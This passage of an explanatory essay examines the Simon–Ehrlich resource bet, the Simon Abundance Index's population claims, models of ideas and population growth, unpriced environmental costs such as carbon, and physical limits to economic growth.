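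The physical stock of a resource is no more useful for forecasting than its reserves. Tilton estimates that, at late-1990s production rates, the copper in the Earth's crust would last 124 million years and copper reserves would last 28 years. Mining most of the copper in the crust would cost far more than anyone would pay.

Simon compared forecasting to horse racing, where a horse's past races are a better guide than a vet's inspection of its bones. But a vet may find a fracture that past races don't reveal. Simon's rule was to project a trend only if there was no convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past. In the example of the stock that runs out in year 50, knowing the stock's size gives such a reason, so even Simon's method needs physical information.

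| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Real price | What buyers give up to get the material | Better technology can hide depletion, and booms, cartels and errors in the price index also affect it |
| Extraction cost | How hard today's ore is to extract | It can fall until the stock is gone |
| Scarcity rent | What owners expect the remaining stock to be worth | It is hard to observe and can fall as ore gets worse |
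| Reserves | What companies have found and can mine at a profit | Companies have little reason to prove more than they need for 20 or 30 years |
| Ore grade | How rich today's ore is | It also falls when better technology makes poor ore profitable |
| Energy per ton | The combined effect of poorer ore and better technology | It leaves out labor and capital, and the ore not yet mined |

None of these indicators includes the cost of pollution. The best evidence that a resource isn't getting scarcer is a falling price together with steady or falling energy use per ton, since cheaper energy or a slump in demand could lower the price even if the resource were getting scarcer. From 1930 to 1970, copper took less energy to produce, but its real price rose. The energy needed per ton has since risen again, following the U-shape that Slade looked for in prices.

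David Murphy points out in Resilience's *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?* (2011) that mining companies can make up for poorer ore by using more energy, which costs them little as long as energy is cheap. If energy became much more expensive, declining ore quality would affect the price of copper far more.

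## Did population growth cause the abundance?

Simon thought population growth was one of the reasons commodities would get cheaper, because more people means more minds working on each shortage. Human Progress supports this in the 2026 edition of the index by reporting that each percentage point of population growth since 1980 "corresponded to" about 6.3 points of growth in abundance. In 2018 Pooley and Tupy went further, writing that if time prices fell as the population rose, they could infer that the fall was a response to population growth.

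### Where the 6.3 comes from

The ratio is the index's growth divided by population growth (536.4 / 85.0). Population is itself a factor in the index, so it appears on both sides of the division. Call population growth *p* (0.85) and the growth in what an hour's work buys *a* (2.44). Then the ratio is

((1 + *p*)(1 + *a*) − 1) / *p* = 1 + *a* + *a*/*p* = 1 + 2.44 + 2.87 = 6.31

The 1 comes from population growth alone. The last term gets larger as population growth gets smaller. If the population had grown by only 10 percent, and the gain from an hour's work had been the same as it actually was, the ratio would be 27.8. A large ratio can therefore result from dividing by a small population increase.

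The ratio also depends on which wage is used. For the bet's five metals in the United States since 1900, Cato Unbound gives a ratio of 11.76 with blue-collar pay and 7.18 with unskilled pay.

The correlation between population and the index is also weak evidence. Human Progress fits a straight line to the index from 1980 to 2025, and the line accounts for 85 percent of the variation. World population also grew in nearly a straight line, by about 84 million people a year, so it correlates with the index at roughly 0.92. Anything else that rose steadily over those 45 years would correlate about as well, such as the age of a person born in 1980. The year-to-year changes match less well. Population grew in all 37 years covered by the 2018 paper, but time prices rose in 16 of them.

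Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper food keeps more people alive.

### Why more people could mean more for each

The best argument for Simon's claim starts from a difference between materials and ideas. If the population doubles and the amount of copper doesn't, there is half as much copper for each person. But once somebody has worked out how to get copper from poor ore, every mine can use the method, and developing it costs the same however many mines there are. Economists call ideas like this nonrival.

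Suppose one person in a million has a useful idea each year. A world of one million people gets one new idea a year, and a world of ten million gets ten. Everyone can use every idea, so each person in the larger world has ten times as many new ideas to draw on as a person in the smaller one.

Population growth also leaves less land per person, which lowers incomes, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) calculates when this would cancel the gain from having more potential inventors. If a third of income goes to landowners, 10 percent more people on the same land lowers income per person by about 3 percent. Total invention then falls only if each person's chance of inventing something drops by more than 9 percent. That would be a strong reaction to a small loss of income, but Kremer did not rule it out. He concluded that a policy of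 raising birth rates could either speed up innovation or slow it down.

### A million years of population growth

Michael Kremer, an economist who later won a Nobel Prize, combined the argument about ideas with Malthus:

1. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the rate at which technology improves is proportional to the population.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people.
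3. The population grows until income per person is back at the level where births and deaths balance.

Together these imply that the *growth rate* of the population is proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people should grow twice as fast. Malthus's geometric growth has a constant rate. Kremer compared his model with estimates going back a million years, some of which are in this table:

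| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

From 10,000 BC to 1960, the world's population grew about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The early figures are rough guesses, but Kremer got similar results with three other sets of estimates.

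This is better evidence than the index's correlation, because a steady trend can't produce it. When Kremer replaced population with the date, the date explained almost nothing. But a suitably chosen exponential function of the date did fit, so some other accelerating cause could have produced the same pattern.

Kremer also compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, which rising seas separated around 10,000 BC. If people are the source of technology, the regions with the most land, and so the most people, should have advanced furthest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer put the odds of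 the other four regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24.

Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, the Old World had nearly all the large animals that people have domesticated. Kremer's equation, fitted to the Old World, also underestimated the population density of the Americas in 1500. It gave 0.056 people per square kilometer, but the figure in his data was 0.36.

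The pattern broke down after the 1960s, when population growth slowed while the population kept rising. Kremer explains this by saying that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. That doesn't change how population affects technology, so by his simple equation technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as in 1960, because the population is almost three times as large. Productivity growth has not sped up like that.

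### Ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, changed the equation to allow for this. In the version that Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses, the growth rate of knowledge is

*α* × *N*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*N* is the number of researchers, and *A* is the stock of knowledge, measured by the productivity it makes possible. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and *α* is a constant. Knowledge can grow at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so it must grow at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *N*. In the long run, income per person therefore grows only if the number of researchers does. The share of people who do research can't rise forever, so long-run income growth requires population growth.

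Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues estimated *β* in 2020 from case studies that included computer chips and crops. They found that maintaining the usual pace of progress in chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to Jones, the case studies imply a *β* of about 3 if researchers don't duplicate each other's work. At that value, each time productivity doubles, the same percentage improvement takes eight times as many researchers (2³).

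With these values, population growth of 1 percent a year raises income per person by a third of a percent a year. The world's population grew 1.85-fold from 1980 to 2025, which would eventually raise income per person by about 23 percent (1.85^(1/3) = 1.23). The amount an hour's work buys rose 3.44-fold. On a logarithmic scale, population growth would account for about a sixth of that increase. The estimate is crude because it uses a general figure for productivity and because new ideas take decades to have their full effect.

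Jones's accounting for the United States gives a similar share. According to For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, he attributes 1.7 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth since the 1950s to temporary sources, including more schooling and a rising share of workers in research. That leaves about 0.3 points for population growth. The two results are not independent, because both rely on similar estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find.

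Bloom and Jones's findings are hard to reconcile with Pooley and Tupy's conclusion that each additional person makes resources "proportionately more plentiful". But the findings also imply that population growth matters more, since a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress.

### More people or more freedom?

Comparisons between countries seem to count against Simon. The populations of North and South Korea, his own example of the difference freedom makes, have both grown about two and a half times since 1950, but only the South became rich. Incomes in China rose from $238 a person in 1952 to $19,800 in 2019, far more than in sub-Saharan Africa, according to figures in Cato Unbound. Africa's population doubled from 1990 to 2015, while China's grew by about a fifth.

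Kremer's model allows for this. Belgium, he wrote, is rich because its schooling and institutions let it use technology that other countries invented. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had more people but made less use of the same ideas. If ideas cross borders, a country's own population matters little, and the theory has to be tested on the whole world. Country comparisons show that other factors matter, such as institutions and openness to trade. China's incomes rose fastest after it began market reforms and opened to trade in the late 1970s, when it could adopt decades of foreign technology.

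Pooley and Tupy accept, as Simon did, that people are not enough and that they also need economic freedom and secure property.

This condition makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. China, India and the former Soviet bloc all moved toward markets after 1980, so the number of people living in market economies grew much faster than the world's population. The spread of markets could explain the index's rise just as well as population growth, and the index can't separate the two effects because it counts everyone equally. The condition also lets people blame any failure of the claim on a lack of freedom, unless someone measures freedom in advance.

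### What will happen when the population shrinks?

A shrinking world population would distinguish between these explanations better than 45 years of growth have. The UN Population Division's current projections, published in 2024, have the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084 (Buchholz, 2026, *Global population growth is slowing*). The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, and one person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked (ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*).

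Newer projections put the peak sooner. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, estimate that the world's birth rate has probably already fallen below replacement, the level at which each generation is as large as the last. The population would still grow for about three decades because so many people are young. They project a peak of about 9 billion in 2056, according to Campanario (2026), in *La carambola a tres bandas de la economía del cambio demográfico*. They fitted a model to 236 countries and territories, and in 219 of them the local trend in fertility was downward, with none leveling off. The decline could be fast, because if women have 1.5 children on average, each generation is about 70 percent as large as the one before.

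Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick write that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman. If people are the ultimate resource, the market does not correct a shortage of that resource as it does a shortage of metals.

Commodity prices alone will be a poor test, because fewer buyers should make raw materials cheaper whoever is right. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, already treats low birth rates as a risk to forecasts of energy demand in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026). If the world's copper mines produced 1 percent less every year, starting from today's 23 million tons, their total output would never exceed 2.3 billion tons (23 million / 0.01), less than half of estimated copper resources. Copper could therefore stay plentiful as the population shrinks, even without new inventions, as long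 as use per person did not grow.

Output per hour worked is a better measure, because the explanations disagree about it:

| If this is right | Commodity prices as the population shrinks | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth makes resources scarcer | Fall with demand | Holds up or improves |
| More people produce more ideas | Fall with demand at first, but may rise later if inventions no longer make up for poorer ore | Slows toward zero |
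| Freedom, schooling and trade matter most | Fall with demand | Continues while these keep spreading |

Jones calculated that if income per person is growing by 1 percent a year when the population starts to shrink by 1 percent a year, income eventually levels off at 60 to 90 percent above its starting point. By his formula, growth would slow to 0.3 or 0.4 percent a year after half a century. With a constant population, income would keep rising without limit, though more and more slowly.

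Not every model gives this result. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity and output can outpace a falling population if research is effective enough.

Countries with shrinking populations can't show whether population growth caused the abundance, because they can use ideas from everywhere else. Japan's population has fallen for 15 years and China's for four, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Which Economies Grow with Shrinking Populations?* Even for the whole world, the answer may take decades to appear, because the number of researchers can keep growing after the population peaks if more people in poor countries get a good education.

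Pooley and Tupy's 2018 paper contains two forecasts that could be compared sooner. They noted that if the trend since 1980 continued, the time prices of commodities would halve every 26 years, which comes to a fall of about 65 percent by 2054. They also forecast a 29 percent fall from population growth, assuming 9.97 billion people in 2054. With Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's figure of 9 billion, the same method gives a fall of about 17 percent, and it would predict rising time prices every year after population peaks.

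So far neither forecast looks good. According to the figures first published for each year, an hour's work bought about 5 percent less in 2025 than in 2018, even though the population had grown by more than half a billion.

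## What does the evidence leave out because it has no price?

In 1995 Ehrlich offered Simon a second bet, on measures such as temperature, air pollution and the number of species. Simon turned it down, but he would have lost on most of these measures. Both the first bet and the Simon Abundance Index use prices, so they leave out things that nobody buys or sells, such as a stable climate.

### The bet Simon refused

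On 12 May 1995 Simon wrote in the San Francisco Chronicle that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, and he offered to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied with 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years, at $1,000 each. Schneider later quoted Simon as answering that he did not bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". The ozone layer wasn't on the list, which mentioned ozone only as a pollutant in the lower atmosphere.

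Simon compared the offer to the Olympics, saying that he would bet on the athletes doing better next time, while Ehrlich wanted to bet on the weather or the state of the track. Simon's challenge had been about human welfare, so he was entitled to refuse. But he had also claimed that the environment was improving, and he declined to bet on that claim.

| What Ehrlich and Schneider expected | By 2004 | Since then |
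|---|---|---|
| 1. Higher temperatures | About 0.3°C warmer than in 1992–94 | Warmer still |
| 2. More carbon dioxide | Up from 359 to 378 parts per million | About 427 in 2025 |
| 3. More nitrous oxide | Up about 2% | Still rising |
| 4. More ozone in the lower atmosphere | Probably up, but records are patchy | Unclear |
| 5. More sulfur dioxide from Asia | Up | Down steeply in China, up in India |
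| 6. Less fertile cropland per person | Down | Down |
| 7. Less farm soil per person | Almost certainly down | Down |
| 8. Less rice and wheat per person | Down 5% from 1992–94 | Back to about the old level |
| 9. Less firewood per person in poor countries | Probably down | Probably down |
| 10. Less virgin tropical moist forest | Down | Down |
| 11. Smaller ocean fish catch per person | Down | Down |
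| 12. Fewer species | Almost certainly, but nobody can count them | The same |
| 13. More AIDS deaths | Up, to about 2 million a year | About 630,000 in 2024 |
| 14. Lower sperm counts, more reproductive disorders | Disputed | Disputed |
| 15. Wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenth | Wider in dollars, unclear as a ratio | The same |

The temperature data come from NASA, the carbon dioxide data from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, and the AIDS death figures from the UN. A reader of the economics blog Econlib (2008) did the calculations for rice and wheat.

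Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) judged the 15 claims on their literal terms in *Care to Wager Again*. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider had won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. In the second part of the study, which used the latest data they could find, Ehrlich and Schneider won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain.

The dates favored Ehrlich this time. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet for a couple of years, so starting from 1992–94 made a bet on warming easier to win. AIDS deaths peaked in 2004, the year the bet would have ended.

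Several of the eleven wins don't show that anything went wrong, either. In Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that some of the predictions are what anyone would expect from continued human progress. Rich people burn hardly any firewood. Cropland per person fell while harvests grew because farmers got more from each hectare, as Simon's theory predicts. Fish farms more than made up for the smaller ocean catch, and AIER reports that the supply of fish per person has risen 27 percent since 1994.

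But nothing has replaced the climate of 1994. Markets don't price seven of the trends: the five about air and climate, the ocean catch (nobody owns fish in the open sea) and the number of species. None of the seven had clearly improved by 2004.

### Why nobody sends a bill for carbon

When copper is short, its price rises, and the search that Simon described begins. A power company that burns coal pays for the coal and its delivery, but it usually pays little or nothing for the carbon dioxide it emits, because nobody owns the atmosphere and can charge for using it. That carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries. Economists call harm like this an external cost.

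A stable climate is also a public good, meaning that nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A company that kept the climate stable could not make people pay, since they would get the benefit anyway. So Simon's process never starts, however many inventors there are.

Fish are a mixed case, because they have a market price once caught but nobody owns them in the sea. When they become scarce the price rises, which encourages fish farming but also encourages boats to go after the wild fish that are left.

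External costs can be small overall and still outweigh the benefits for some of the people affected. Farmers in Southeast Asia burn fields, and the smoke drifts across borders. Jacobsen (2026), in *Comments on "When Trade Burns the Air"*, summarizes a working paper that puts the damage at 11 cents for each dollar of the region's farm exports. The damage averages 2.3 percent of the gains from trade, but it exceeds the gains in neighbors such as China.

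The missing costs also make commodities look cheaper than they are. Sabin's examples, in the Bangor Daily News' *In a world in flux* (2013), are deep-water oil drilling and mountaintop-removal coal mining, which help keep energy cheap but put ecosystems at risk. After the first bet, Meadows reported a harsher version of this argument, that commodity prices fall only because people refuse to count the real costs.

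### What a ton of coal would cost

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of all the future harm from releasing one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put it at $190 for a ton released in 2020, with a range from $120 to $340.

Burning a ton of good power-station coal releases about 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide, and in 2025 the coal itself cost a little over $100. With a price of $100:

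| Estimate | Harm per ton of carbon dioxide | Harm per ton of coal | Coal price plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, low | $120 | $288 | $388 |
| EPA, central | $190 | $456 | $556 |
| EPA, high | $340 | $816 | $916 |
| First Trump administration | $1 to $7 | $2 to $17 | $102 to $117 |

On the EPA's central estimate, a buyer of coal who paid for the harm would pay more than five times the market price. A peer-reviewed estimate by Kevin Rennert and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2022, is almost the same at $185, but its range is $44 to $413. Even at $44, including the harm would double the price of coal.

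The figures differ so much mainly because of the discount rate, which sets how much future harm counts today, and the choice of whose harm to count. The EPA's range comes from discount rates of 2.5, 2 and 1.5 percent, while the first Trump administration used 3 and 7 percent. It also counted only damage inside the United States, although American carbon dioxide warms every country. In 2025 the second Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon wherever the law allowed.

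The harm per ton also grows over time. For carbon dioxide released in 2050, the EPA's central estimate is $310 per ton, or $744 for each ton of coal burned. Even if coal were free by then, burning a ton would cost the world more than it does now, including what the coal costs today. Measured by price alone, coal would seem to grow more abundant throughout that time.

Adding these costs to the Simon Abundance Index would change it little. Coal, oil and three kinds of natural gas make up five of its 50 commodities. If counting the harm made all five of these fuels five times as expensive in 2025 and left their 1980 prices unchanged, the index would drop from 636 to about 540 (636.4 / 5^0.1). This overstates the effect for oil and gas, but it ignores the fuel used to produce the other 45 commodities. The index measures what buyers can afford, and most people harmed by the carbon dioxide from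 burning coal did not buy that coal.

### Damage instead of scarcity

When Ehrlich died, Suderman (2026), in *The Media's Overpopulation Panic*, nominated him as "History's Wrongest Man". A friend of Ehrlich's for thirty years answered in *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, a March 2026 essay on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The essay says Ehrlich came to accept that he had known too little economics in 1980 to see how strongly markets push commodity prices down. It says he also came to believe that the most important things the environment provides, such as clean air and a stable climate, are public goods that prices don't reflect. The essay concludes that Ehrlich was right about what matters more, although Simon was right about traded commodities.

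The point about public goods is correct, because Simon's evidence of falling metal prices cannot show that people will solve a problem that has no price. But the essayist makes too much of the second bet. Fewer than half of the 15 trends were about public goods, and four were about land, grain and firewood, which people own and sell. Being right about climate also doesn't make the forecasts that made Ehrlich famous correct, since those were about food. His 1968 remark that environmental damage might do more harm than any food shortage has held up better than his forecast of famine.

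In Cato Unbound, the environmental scientist Giorgos Kallis agreed with Pooley and Tupy on almost everything about the first bet, including that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages. But he doubted that the bet was still relevant, because "the problem now is not scarcity, but damage". He compared taking comfort about climate change from Simon's win to asking someone who picked the 1985 basketball champions to predict an election.

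Kallis cited the UN's International Resource Panel for the claim that resource use causes 80 percent of global biodiversity loss. The panel's 2024 *Global Resources Outlook* attributes more than 90 percent of the biodiversity loss from land use to crops and forestry, a narrower measure that leaves out losses from overfishing, for example. Extracting and processing materials of all kinds causes more than 55 percent of greenhouse gas emissions and 40 percent of the health damage from fine particles in the air.

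Farming accounts for most of the loss of species on land, and mining for little of it. This is awkward for Simon's side, because crops are the commodities whose prices have fallen most reliably. But the higher yields that made grain cheap also spared land. At 1970 yields, farmers would need more than twice as much land to grow today's harvest. The low price of grain leaves out some of the damage farming does to nature, but growing as much grain at the old yields would have been more expensive and probably more damaging.

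### Sulfur and carbon

Simon replied that pollution falls as countries get richer. In 1996 he wrote, correctly, that the major kinds of air and water pollution in advanced countries had been declining for decades. Economists use the term "environmental Kuznets curve" for the pattern in which pollution first rises with income and then falls.

Asian sulfur dioxide emissions, the fifth item on Ehrlich's list, seem to be following the same course. Xie (2024) notes in *China's Manufacturing Pollution, Environmental Regulation and Trade* that China's emissions grew much more slowly than its factory output between 1998 and 2012. Satellite measurements show that China's emissions fell by about 75 percent from 2007 to 2016, while India's rose by half.

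But income alone doesn't clean the air. In the closing chapter of his book, Sabin credits environmental laws with the steep fall in American pollution. One of those laws put a price on pollution. In 1990 Congress limited the sulfur dioxide that power plants could release and let companies trade permits to release it. Emissions from those plants have since fallen by more than 90 percent, partly because of cheap natural gas and later rules. Once emissions had a price, companies found cheaper ways to avoid them, much as Simon would have predicted.

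Carbon is harder to price than sulfur because most of the harm falls outside the country that makes the law. A government that taxes carbon imposes the whole cost on its own voters, who get only part of the benefit. According to the World Bank, carbon taxes and permits covered about 28 percent of the world's emissions in 2025, at an average of $19 a ton. That averages about $5 a ton over all emissions, compared with the EPA's estimate of $190 a ton in damage.

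In the article for AIER, the economist Vincent Geloso, who helped score the second bet, blames governments for some of the warming. Countries that use more than a quarter of the world's oil subsidize fuel, and studies estimate that ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by between 5 and 36 percent. The criticism is fair, since Simon always said that markets need good institutions to solve problems. But by those estimates at least 64 percent of emissions would remain, because ending a subsidy only raises the price of fuel to what it costs to produce.

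### Does solar power follow Simon's pattern?

Electricity from new large solar plants cost about 42 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.3 cents in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. A coal plant releases roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. If each ton does $190 of harm, the harm alone comes to about 19 cents a kilowatt-hour, more than four times the 2024 cost of solar power. This comparison leaves out the cost of storing electricity for the night.

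Cheap solar power looks like the last step of Simon's theory, in which the substitute ends up cheaper than the original. The early steps were different, because the climate has no price that could rise and prompt inventors to look for a substitute. Governments created the market instead. Germany and Japan subsidized buyers, and China supported manufacturers. As with Borlaug's wheat, public money came first, and private ingenuity then brought the cost down.

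Kallis accepted that clean energy was advancing but thought that even optimistic projections pointed to 3 degrees of warming or more by 2100. The outlook has since improved a little. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8 degrees under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 if countries kept their climate pledges. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tons that year, and solar power can't replace extinct species.

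### Longer lives on a warmer planet

Simon suggested other measures for a bet, including life expectancy, food supply, fish consumption with fish farms included, and deaths from skin cancer. He would have won easily on all of these except skin cancer deaths, whose age-adjusted rate rose slightly. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 to 68.7 years over the period the bet would have covered, and to 72.6 by 2018. People also had more calories and more fish. From this, Desrochers and colleagues conclude that his optimism was "largely validated".

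It was, for those years. The environment got worse on most of Ehrlich's measures and people lived longer anyway, which is evidence against the view that the damage would shorten lives by 2004, or even by 2018. But life expectancy in 2018 is weak evidence about harm that hasn't happened yet. In Simon's Olympic comparison, the state of the track matters a great deal if it gets worse with every Games. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and most of the EPA's $190 is damage to people who will live decades after someone burns the coal.

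Sabin thinks the environment could change as Ehrlich predicted while society keeps improving as Simon predicted. He asked the public for a better test and found flaws in most of the suggestions. The cost of storm damage, for instance, rises when storms get stronger, but also when people build more expensive houses on the coast.

The ozone layer, which Simon gave as an example of what he wouldn't bet on, is now recovering. Governments agreed in a 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and UN scientists expect it to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040. Simon would have won a long enough bet on it, but because of the treaty rather than prices.

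## Does past abundance show that growth has no limits?

Past prices cannot show that growth has no limits, because growth at a steady percentage produces enormous numbers within a few centuries. The Simon Abundance Index has risen 4.2 percent a year since 1980. At that rate, it would reach 61 times today's level in a hundred years (1.042^100 ≈ 61).

If copper mining grew that fast, it would use up the estimated 5 billion tons of copper resources in about 56 years. The index can rise without such growth in mining because it measures what people can afford, not what they use. Simon's followers think economic growth can keep decoupling from physical resource use indefinitely, but several physicists disagree.

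### Finite atoms, endless combinations

In 2018 Pooley and Tupy compared the Earth to a piano, which has only 88 keys but can play an endless number of tunes. The planet's atoms are also fixed in number, but people can keep finding new ways to arrange them. In Cato Unbound, their side accepted the laws of thermodynamics and that the number of atoms is finite, but replied that economics is about "the value of things". They quoted the economist Thomas Sowell, who pointed out that cavemen had the same natural resources as we do and lacked only the knowledge to use them.

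The number of combinations really is vast. There are about 7 trillion ways to choose ten of the 92 elements from hydrogen to uranium, before deciding on proportions or temperatures. Testing them all at a million a day would take nearly 20,000 years.

But most combinations are useless, and the evidence on research productivity suggests that good ideas get harder to find. There can also be many possibilities and still a limit to how good the best one is. There are endless ways to design a lamp, but no white lamp can give more than about 251 lumens per watt, according to Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). The best LEDs gave 60 to 80 when that article appeared. Some bulbs now give about 210, roughly three times as much, which leaves only about 20 percent to gain.

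### Seven billion years

In the 1990s Simon wrote that existing technology could provide food, clothing and energy for an ever-growing population "for the next seven billion years". Deeshaa's *Julian Simon* (2024) quotes the sentence.

The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms and a human body has about 10^28, so the galaxy has enough atoms for at most 10^42 people. If today's 8.2 billion people increased by 1 percent a year, a little faster than now, they would reach that number in about 7,400 years. The claim is about seven billion years, which is almost a million times longer.

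The physicist Albert Bartlett, who criticized the claim, reported that Simon had meant seven *million* years, which is still nearly a thousand times too long. Lecture notes titled *Julian Simon, Optimist and Critic of Env. Pessimism* list moving to other suns among Simon's answers to scarcity, but the calculation already includes every atom in the galaxy.

The sentence could be literally true if the population grew extremely slowly. Growing at a constant rate, it would have to add fewer than 90 people in the first year to stay below 10^42 for seven billion years. But Simon's followers no longer base their argument on an ever-growing population. Cato Unbound's *How Dematerialization Is Changing the World* (2021) cites a projection that the population will peak at about 8.9 billion around 2060 and fall to 7.8 billion by 2100.

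### How soon would waste heat matter?

Energy use hits a limit much sooner than population does. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out how soon in *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), on the website Resilience. (He is not the David Murphy who criticized the 1980 bet.)

American energy use has grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650. Murphy assumed 2.3 percent for the world, because that rate gives a tenfold increase every century, and he started from 12 terawatts, or 12 trillion watts. Solar panels covering all the world's land, at 20 percent efficiency, would produce about 7,000 terawatts, enough for 275 years of growth. Perfectly efficient panels over the land and the oceans would be enough for about 400 years. Panels surrounding the Sun and capturing all its output would meet demand for 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy would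 meet it for about 2,500.

Nuclear fusion would get around the shortage of sunlight, but it would add heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the surface temperature in kelvin is roughly

*T* = 288 × (1 + *E*/122,000)^(1/4)

Here 288 kelvin, or 15°C, is the current average temperature, *E* is energy use from sources other than sunlight, in terawatts, and 122,000 terawatts is the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

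| Years of growth at 2.3% | Energy use (terawatts) | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.01% | 15°C |
| 100 | 120 | 0.1% | 15°C |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1% | 16°C |
| 300 | 12,000 | 10% | 22°C |
| 400 | 120,000 | 98% | 69°C |
| 430 | 240,000 | 196% | 105°C |

The oceans would boil after a little more than 400 years. Much of the planet would be uninhabitable long before then. This would happen sooner than the table suggests because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat.

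In Murphy's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, an imagined conversation published by Resilience, the economist asks whether technology could beam waste heat away. The physicist answers that lasers and radio waves carry high-grade energy, whereas waste heat is what remains after people have used that energy. Moving industry into space would help, but the Sun's output would still be a limit.

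Murphy calls his own assumptions "deeply flawed", mainly because energy use should grow more slowly once the population stops growing. Slower growth would delay the limit, but energy use still can't keep growing by a steady percentage on Earth. The reply that economic value isn't matter is compatible with this limit.

### Can value grow without energy?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same reasoning to the whole economy. He calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2 percent a year would be 3 × 10^70 times larger after 8,200 years. People could not travel beyond the galaxy in that time, so every atom in it would have to support several economies the size of today's.

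Some readers objected that quality of life could keep improving without more material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by estimating how good life would have to become. He imagined that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person who spent a whole year as happy as in that second. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that total value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times better still.

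Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved that this is impossible, and his argument depends on what growth means. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing each year's output with the previous year's and linking the results together, so nobody has to judge whether the last year's output is worth 10^70 times the first year's. Karnofsky assumes that each 2 percent is a real gain in whatever makes output valuable. If the gain is smaller, measured growth could continue for longer but would mean less.

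In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, Murphy assumed that energy use levels off, energy efficiency doubles, and the economy still grows by 5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, activities that need hardly any energy would have to make up 98 percent of the economy by the end of this century. He allowed only a doubling of efficiency because about two-thirds of American energy goes through heat engines, such as car engines and power-station turbines, and physics prevents them from becoming much more than twice as efficient. Electric motors avoid some of the energy loss in heat engines, but even a fourfold gain in efficiency would only delay the limit.

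Growth of 5 percent is fast, and the world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1970. But the same thing happens more slowly at 2 percent. Jacks's 40 commodities were worth about 12 percent of world output in 2011. Suppose spending on them never rises after inflation, the rest of the economy grows just fast enough for total output to rise by 2 percent a year, and the population stays at 10 billion:

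| Years from now | World output (now = 1) | Share spent on raw materials | People on average incomes who could buy them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12% | 1.2 billion |
| 100 | 7.2 | 1.7% | 166 million |
| 500 | 20,000 | 0.0006% | 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 400 million | 0.00000003% | 3 |

After a thousand years, three ordinary people could buy all the food, fuel and metal in the world. Murphy finds it bizarre that a vital resource at its physical limit could be so cheap. He also argues that farmers' pay would sink far below everyone else's, but farmers can earn as much as other people if a few of them, with better machines, grow all the food. American farming and mining shrank to a small share of output during the twentieth century without making farmers or miners poor.

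His point about price is stronger, because if three people could buy everything, somebody would try, and the price would go up. What happens to growth then depends on how well people can substitute other things for energy and materials:

- **If people already have all the materials they want**, the price stays low, the share keeps falling, and growth barely slows. Food may be like this, since nobody wants to eat ten times as much.
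- **If people spend a constant share of income on materials**, growth slows but doesn't stop. With 12 percent of spending going to things whose quantity is fixed, and the rest of the economy growing by 2 percent, total growth is about 1.8 percent.
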